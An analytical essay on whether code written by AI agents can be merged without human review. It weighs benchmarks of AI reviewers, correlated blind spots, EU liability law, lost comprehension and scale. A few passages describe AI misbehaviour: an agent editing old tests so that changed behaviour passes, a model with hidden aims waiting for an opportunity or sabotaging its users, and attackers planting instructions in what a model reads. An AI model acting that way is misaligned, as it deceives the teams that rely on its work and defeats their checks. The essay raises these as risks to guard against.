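Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its AI reviewer had raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked under 1% of its findings as incorrect. Neither figure measures how many faults it missed. If 100 changes each contained a fault, a reviewer that correctly flagged ten of them and didn't comment on the rest would have no incorrect findings but would miss 90 faults. The 1% may also be too low, since engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect. Anthropic did not present the tool as a replacement for people at the time, and said that approving a change was "still a human call".

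An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems in the test found about a third. Those systems used GPT-5.2 and other older or smaller models in simple set-ups, so the result is weak evidence about the best reviewers of late 2026.

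Yang and colleagues came closer to the comparison that Monperrus had asked for. Human reviewers had caught half of their 1,000 bugs before the merge, while the other half got past review and were fixed by people later. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The human catch rate of 50% follows from how the set was built, though Yang and colleagues came across roughly equal numbers of both kinds while collecting the bugs.

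| Who reviews the change | Bugs caught | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Both | 82.1% | 17.9% |

On these figures, a team that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would let through 44% fewer bugs. A team that used both and then dropped its human reviewers would let through 57% more. So AI reviewers can find more bugs than people, as Monperrus argues, even if people still find bugs the AI misses, as his critics argue.

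Whether those extra bugs justify the cost of reading depends on the stakes. The earlier example, with p = 2% and $20,000 at stake, assumed that people would catch half of the faults Opus 5 missed, but in Yang and colleagues' data they caught about 36%. At that rate, reading a change would save about $41, well below its cost of $75, which supports Monperrus on routine changes. But the catch rate fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code. If Opus 5 did that much worse and people did no worse, reading would save between $67 and $78, about what it costs.

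The benchmark has limits that affect people and AI differently. It contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so missing any other bug doesn't lower a reviewer's score. The changes go back to 2015, so people wrote most of the code. People were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can do without human reviewers only for narrow, low-stakes changes, whereas Monperrus would do without them for the "vast majority" of changes.

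A team that has stopped reading code mainly needs to know about the agents' mistakes that tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang studied such mistakes in November in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites, and that had passed the SWE-bench tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could run the code and write their own tests.

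| Reviewer, at high effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | 1 cent |

At low effort, the three models accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong patches. Even the best setting would only reduce the share of faulty changes in the earlier example from 2% to about 0.9%, which is still above the 0.75% at which reading stops being worthwhile. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that checks code in this way, so they had no obvious motive to make AI reviewers look bad.

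The 45% figure may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. Yang and colleagues also spent only about $3 on each review by Opus 5, while a review by Anthropic's own tool costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. Spending more does help. In their tests, raising one small model's effort to the maximum increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

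AI reviewers do far worse on the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with human reviewers and found that the AI reviewers raised 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did best at spotting outdated instructions, which they could check against the code. If agents follow these files in every change they make, one bad instruction can cause many faults, so a team with little time for reading might do well to spend it on these files.

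### Shared blind spots

Monperrus proposes using several agents to catch faults that one agent would miss, but this works well only if the agents miss different faults. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults at random. Then 0.4% of changes get through with a fault. But if the reviewer can never detect half of the faults, perhaps because it misreads requests in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, then 1% of changes get through with one of those faults. The reviewer also misses 20% of the other faults, which adds 0.2%, for a total of 1.2%.

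| Number of AI reviewers | Faulty changes left if each misses 20% at random | Faulty changes left if no reviewer can see half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 1.04% |
| 3 | 0.016% | 1.008% |

With $20,000 at stake, the team in the middle column can stop reading the code after adding one AI reviewer. The team in the right-hand column can't get below 1% however many reviewers of the same kind it adds, so it still benefits from a human reader who catches what they miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are likely to resemble the right-hand column, because they share much of their training. It adds that a reviewer with no specification can only check the code against itself.

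*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are very accurate. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance on a question with four options. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the figure doesn't measure how often two models overlook the same bug.

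*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code. When two separate Claude sessions reviewed the same work, both found 52.2% of the errors that either found. For pairs of different models, the overlap was 37 to 46%. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer than Claude. The study was small, and Song discarded one set of results because nothing confirmed that they were genuine model output.

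Osmani is more confident that mixing models helps. He cites an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that a team should run two reviewers that are built differently. But the count includes every comment, whether or not it pointed to a real fault, so the low overlap could also come from tools raising different trivial complaints.

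Yang and colleagues' results, which count only known bugs, are less encouraging. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs on average. If three such reviews missed bugs independently, together they would find about 92%. An agent that combined three of them found 60.8%, and one that combined reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, found 59.8%. The reviewers probably all found the same bugs hard. The combining agent may also have discarded some correct findings, but it would have had to discard a great many to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

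People and AI seem to miss fairly different bugs. The share of bugs missed by both Opus 5 and the human reviewers was 17.9%, compared with the 14% expected if they had missed bugs independently. This is the best evidence for keeping some human readers, even though they weren't better reviewers than AI. A person who finds fewer bugs overall than a second AI reviewer can still find more of the ones that the first AI missed.

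Two of the failures in Yang and colleagues' study suggest where some blind spots come from. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the change description and a code comment both stated what a condition was meant to do. The code did something else, but every model tested accepted it. In another project, Opus 5 used a faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file. In 95.6% of runs, the agents opened the file that contained the bug, but they correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only 8% of their steps.

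Memory may also make an AI reviewer less reliable. Given only the request, Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce two thirds of the new lines in Django's official fixes, so it had probably seen them in training. Shen and colleagues found that it accepted 71% of the wrong patches when it relied on a remembered fix and 46% when it didn't. The remembered cases may have been harder for other reasons, but remembering the fix evidently didn't keep the model from accepting incorrect patches.

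### Tests the agent didn't write

Running the code avoids some of these problems, because convincing comments don't stop a broken program from crashing. Tests offer less protection if the agent also writes them, since they can repeat its misreading of the request. Osmani warns of a worse case, in which an agent changes what a program does and then edits the old tests to match, so they all pass even though the new behaviour is wrong. He advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. He also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool breaks the code in small ways to see whether any test fails.

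Bun's move to another programming language shows how tests can help when the agent didn't write them. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a third language, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions. Willison (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who led the work, had agents criticize each other's code and watched their output for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. The new version went into Claude Code in June, and hardly anyone noticed. Few projects have tests that thorough, and a new feature has none until somebody writes them.

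Willison wrote in August that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. But when three frontier models found security holes in Datasette, his tool for publishing data, he and a colleague spent almost a week on the fixes. For most of the holes, one of them worked with agents to write a test that exposed the problem and the other worked with agents to fix it, so two people looked at the problem and the fix had a separate check. A team could get part of this benefit without people by having different models write the tests and the code, but the results on shared blind spots suggest that the check would be less independent.

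### Where practitioners disagree

Practitioners dispute the direction of only three of the 67 claimed effects in Agarwal and colleagues' causal theory, which links 26 constructs such as review load, reviewer skill and code quality. They disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, whether it makes code more or less secure, and whether rules about review make changes wait longer.

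The third dispute is the easiest to settle. Requiring a person to approve every change slows a team down, but requiring one only for risky changes can speed it up. The first two disputes depend on what AI reviewers catch, and practitioners cite different figures for that. One source in the sample reports that the AI reviewer CodeRabbit caught about 82% of planted bugs, while Osmani cites a benchmark in which it caught 44%. Both figures could be accurate, because planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones.

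Practitioners mostly agree that automated review gets changes merged faster, but they also tend to say it weakens a team's shared knowledge of its code. This contradicts Monperrus's claim that agents can support that shared knowledge too. None of these opinions has been tested. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the quality of review depends on how skilled a team's reviewers are and how the team organizes their work, and that AI doesn't determine whether it gets better or worse.

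As the creator of Claude Code, Cherny might be expected to side with Monperrus. But in a statement that Willison quoted in September 2026, he said that production code "should have a higher bar" if Claude wrote it than if a person did. He listed the safeguards Anthropic uses:

- many tests and many lint rules, which automatically reject code that breaks set conventions
- tests in which Claude tries out the whole product as a user would
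- daily fuzzing run by Claude
- automated code reviews and security reviews
- automated refactoring.

Without these, he said, a team can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain.

A higher standard does not have to mean more human reading, and software performs every check on Cherny's list. Several of the checks rely on Claude's judgement and may share its blind spots, so a team that copies the list should not count it as five independent checks. Lint rules and crashes during fuzzing don't have this problem, because their results don't depend on how plausible the code looks. Anthropic also has people read critical changes to the core of Claude Code, a step that Cherny's list leaves out.

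Osmani thinks the amount of review should depend on how much harm a failure would do. He would give a routine settings change an automated check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. He treats an AI review as evidence, not a decision, and wants a person to be responsible for every merge. He says that when one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, they can all be confidently wrong in the same place. He also thinks AI reviewers rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

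Osmani's example of someone who can reasonably stop reading code is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours, and requires every change to pass an automated check. He knows what each change is for because he planned it, and he has no large team that needs to understand the code. Osmani warns that a team with many users and a ten-year-old system could copy his routine and have far more incidents.

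## Which objections remain if agents make no more mistakes than people?

If serious faults became no more common in agents' changes than in those of competent programmers, that alone wouldn't justify merging agents' changes unread, because teams read most of what their colleagues write. In Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data, only about 14% of merged human-written pull requests had no human review. An agent's change would need no closer reading than a colleague's, but whether either needs reading would still depend on how much work the reading takes and how large the possible loss is. A human-level fault rate also wouldn't answer critics' objections about responsibility, understanding, volume, intent and trust.

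### Who answers for the code?

An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and nobody can sue it. Willison gives this as one reason he is uneasy about code he hasn't read. People harmed by code need somebody to compensate them, and whoever writes it needs a reason to take care.

European law makes companies responsible for compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and anyone who develops it or sells it under their own name is its manufacturer. If a defect harms somebody, the manufacturer must pay even if it wasn't careless. According to a recital reprinted by Lexaris, a legal website, the rules cover cloud software and providers of AI systems.

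A manufacturer's liability doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That standard is objective, so a company probably couldn't meet it by showing that none of its staff had read the code. It also can't exclude its liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. The company may rebut the presumption, but this could be hard if nobody there can explain the program.

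The directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A patient could claim for an injury caused by faulty dosing software, but a shop that loses $20,000 when its stock program fails would have to rely on its contract or on other law. Data leaks aren't covered either, so most claims over them would fall under data protection law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would include many weekend projects.

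A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It requires manufacturers to design, develop and maintain these products with appropriate cybersecurity (McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They have 24 hours to do so, and most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The reporting duty extends to older products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, but manufacturers don't have to search them for unknown problems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company that ships code nobody has read must therefore be able to work out quickly what an attack affects.

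Liability law gives companies a reason to take care, but not agents. That matters less if somebody has measured the agent's fault rate, because a programmer's reputation is mainly a reason to expect careful work, and the measurement shows how careful the agent's work is. Reputation still helps with unfamiliar tasks that have no record, because a programmer who fears blame has a reason to slow down and ask.

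Buyers can instead rely on the finished product's track record. Willison says that a large company choosing software to manage customer records should want at least two other giant companies to have used it successfully for six months. Within a team, people can remain responsible for the code. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample says that reviews improve when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. But an engineer may then have to answer for code they were given no time to check. It seems fairer to hold responsible whoever decided that such changes could be merged without anyone reading them.

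Court cases under the directive will show whether people harmed by code that nobody read get compensation as readily as other victims, but they won't settle whether engineers ought to understand the code they approve.

### Can people manage a program they don't understand?

People who stop reading a program may lose the ability to repair it, plan its development or judge an agent's proposals. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 blog posts and other sources about this loss, mostly by practitioners. One source describes a fix that takes ten minutes when somebody understands the system and four hours when nobody does. If an outage costs $5,000 an hour, the extra time costs about $19,000, which would pay for reading about 255 changes at $75 each. A team that has one such outage for every 2,000 changes still saves money by not reading them all, but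 it could easily afford to have somebody study the parts most likely to fail.

Three experiments published in 2026 measured how much understanding people lose when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

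In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The agent's users produced more accurate games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users despite starting with better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

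Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions testing their understanding, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. These groups had only seven and six members, and the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand. That group still scored below the average chatbot user, so reviewing code may not teach people as much as writing it.

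In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people could find faults in code they had just produced. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and another with help from a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. For a third method, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the two methods a participant had written and five in a ready-made solution to the third.

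| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Vibe coders are probably closer to the last row than to the second, because they haven't read the code they accepted. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer. Someone would have to search the same code about 20 times to lose the time saved, though they would also miss more faults each time. The code consisted of single methods, and some participants expected the gap to grow in larger programs.

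Oertel and colleagues summarize smaller studies with less clear results. In one study of 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved their performance on an existing program but not their understanding of it. Another study, of 21 people, found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI.

None of the three main experiments followed professionals working on a large program for months. The experiments also used older or weaker models, but this matters less here than it does for fault rates, because a stronger agent would probably leave people with even less to do and so fewer chances to learn.

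*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for two elite contests. The data can't show that AI caused the slowdown, because people who were already losing interest may have let AI do more.

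The usual reply is that agents can explain code whenever somebody needs to understand it. The Claude Code team already asks Claude before asking a colleague. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, two participants who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked their agent to explain the code scored no higher than those who pasted in the task's requirements. These groups are too small to settle the question, and people may ask for explanations because they are already confused.

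*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that assistants often explain what code does but not why it suits the project or what alternatives they considered. An agent can also invent a plausible reason for its design afterwards. One source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review therefore calls generated explanations "useful as a starting point" but no substitute for a team deciding what it believes.

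Some teams have stopped trying to understand the code before they fix it. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes letting AI inspect bugs because people can't understand the code. If agents are as good at repairs as people who know the program, this works until the agent is unavailable or its fixes keep failing. The team also depends on the company that supplies the agent.

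To find out how much understanding the code matters, researchers could have two groups of teams maintain copies of the same program for a year, with only one group reading the changes. Each group would then handle the same outages, some with agents and some without. If both groups recovered equally fast with agents, the only remaining reason to read the changes would be to prepare for times when agents are unavailable. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) observed 14 sessions of developers working with AI, but it does not show whether their understanding would last for months.

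### Is the human error rate low enough?

A fault rate that a team can tolerate at human speed may be too high at an agent's speed. A mistake with a one-in-a-million chance per decision happens about ten times in ten million decisions. In *Why Human-Level AI Won't Be Enough*, Tornhill argues that agents as good as today's best engineers would still be inadequate, because they would produce far more code and people would use them to build more complicated systems.

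Suppose a team merges 200 changes a month and 1% of them contain a serious fault that costs $20,000. Agents then let the team merge 2,000 changes a month.

| Changes a month | Share with a serious fault | Serious faults a month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | $40,000 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | $400,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | $40,000 |

If the team makes ten times as many changes at the same fault rate, it gets ten times as many faults. To return to two faults a month, its agents would have to cause one-tenth as many faults per change as the people they replaced.

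The rate of mistakes may also rise as output grows. Tornhill notes that researchers have long linked faults to large modules, large changes and code that changes often. One reason could be that changes interfere with each other. 200 changes form 19,900 pairs that could conflict, while ten times as many changes form about two million, a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs touch unrelated parts of a program, so this is an upper limit, but faults could still grow faster than output.

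Supporters can reply that ten times the changes may also bring ten times the benefit. If the extra changes go into nine new products with their own customers, each customer meets no more faults than before, and more people get software they want. The objection is much stronger when all 2,000 changes go into one program, because the same users then face all the faults and may not want new features ten times as often.

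Tornhill doubts that training can make agents much better than human experts, because the hardest decisions depend on context and rarely come with a correct answer to learn from. His argument is plausible for design, but less so for properties a machine can check, such as whether a program can crash. He proposes building environments in which unreliable agents still produce acceptable results.

For example, the team could release each change to 5% of its users first. Suppose this exposes 80% of the faults before the full release, and the loss is proportional to the number of users affected. The average fault then costs $4,800, and 20 of them cost $96,000 a month. This is much less than $400,000, but still more than twice the original $40,000. A trial release also helps only with faults that someone notices during the trial, and a security hole can go unnoticed.

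Teams can test Tornhill's argument by tracking the total harm to each user as output grows. If that total stays level or falls, their agents and safeguards are improving fast enough, even if each change is no safer than a person's.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

An agent that never made a programming mistake would still have to guess or ask when neither the request nor the code settles a choice. Suppose someone asks an agent to add subscriptions to a website. When a customer's card fails, the program could close the account at once or allow a week to pay. Either version would work and pass its tests. The owner may want to keep customers, or may have promised investors to cut unpaid accounts, and the agent can't know this unless somebody tells it.

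The reasons for a choice also disappear after somebody makes it. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this "intent debt", the loss of a recorded purpose behind the code. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources compares agents with an engineer who leaves the company. The engineer's knowledge survives in memory, notes and messages, but when an AI session ends, everything in its context is gone. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say the missing reasons make review slower and less effective, because they have to work out what a change was for before they can judge it.

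This part of the problem looks fixable. Unlike a departing engineer's memory, an agent's whole session can be saved, and a company can have the agent record each decision, the alternatives and the reason. The record would show only what the agent considered, which may not include what mattered to the customer.

Human programmers pick up many unstated preferences from meetings and earlier arguments, and an agent with access to the same conversations could learn many of them too. When nobody has a preference until they see the result, more capable agents can at least make it easy to try several versions.

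The objection is therefore a good reason to involve people in choosing and trying out software, but a weaker reason to have them read code. The website's owner would learn more from a list of the agent's ten main assumptions than from 1,000 lines of code. Reading the code matters more for choices that people rarely notice when using the software, such as how long it keeps the data of customers who have left. A company could measure the problem by giving agents and new employees the same requests and the same chance to ask questions, then counting how often the requester wanted something else. It could also record how many of those mismatches someone reading the code would have caught.

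### Accuracy is different from trustworthiness

A low rate of accidental faults doesn't show that a model is pursuing its users' aims, or how it behaves when an attacker plants instructions in something it reads. If a team checks 10,000 ordinary changes and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of ordinary changes are faulty. But an attacker chooses the conditions of an attack, and the 10,000 changes may not include any made under similar conditions. A model with aims of its own could likewise do honest work until it had an unusual opportunity to pursue those aims.

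People can be dishonest or open to bribes too, so companies limit what each employee can access, require two people for sensitive actions and keep records. The same measures work on agents to some extent, even if nobody knows what an agent's goals are.

Copies of one model can all fail at once, which is unlikely in a group of employees. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ one programmer, and one programmer in 1,000 would sabotage their employer. On average, one company is sabotaged. If all 1,000 companies instead use the same model, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it would sabotage its users, the average is still one, but probably either every company is sabotaged or none is. Having other copies of that model check the work would offer little protection, because AI reviewers that run on the same model would share its flaws and blind spots.

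Reading the code is only a partial remedy, since even experts missed a deliberately hidden bug in Yee's voting-machine experiment. Limits on what the program and its agent can do would often protect users better. Evidence that the model is trustworthy would have to come from tests in which people try to mislead it, and from methods of identifying its aims that don't rely on its own account. Even then, testers could rule out only the attacks and motives they had thought of.

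### Which objections could progress remove?

Most of these objections mix questions about ability, institutions and values.

| Objection | What more capable agents could do | What institutions could do | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Little | Assign liability and compensate victims | Whether people must understand what they answer for |
| Comprehension debt | Explain and repair code better | Keep people who know the critical parts | How far to depend on systems nobody understands |
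| Scale | Cut the fault rate as fast as output grows | Release changes in stages | How many faults are worth accepting for more software |
| Unwritten intent | Guess better and ask better questions | Record decisions and reasons | Who should make the choices |
| Trustworthiness | Little by itself | Limit access and test with attackers in mind | How much risk of a rare disaster to accept |

Better agents could come closest to removing the objection about scale, since a low enough fault rate would answer it at any given volume of code. But more ability could make the trustworthiness problem worse, because a more capable model with the wrong aims would also be better at hiding them.

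Some objections were always about values. One developer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues used to feel like a craftsman and now feels like a factory manager. No benchmark could show that this developer is wrong to mind the change. An employer may still decide that the benefits of using agents outweigh that loss, and a hobbyist may keep writing code by hand for enjoyment.

Open-source projects have begun to set rules that reflect such judgements. Michels and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes, while the Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions. The Linux label shows that AI helped with a change but not whether a person has read the code, which anyone who objects to unread code would also need to know.
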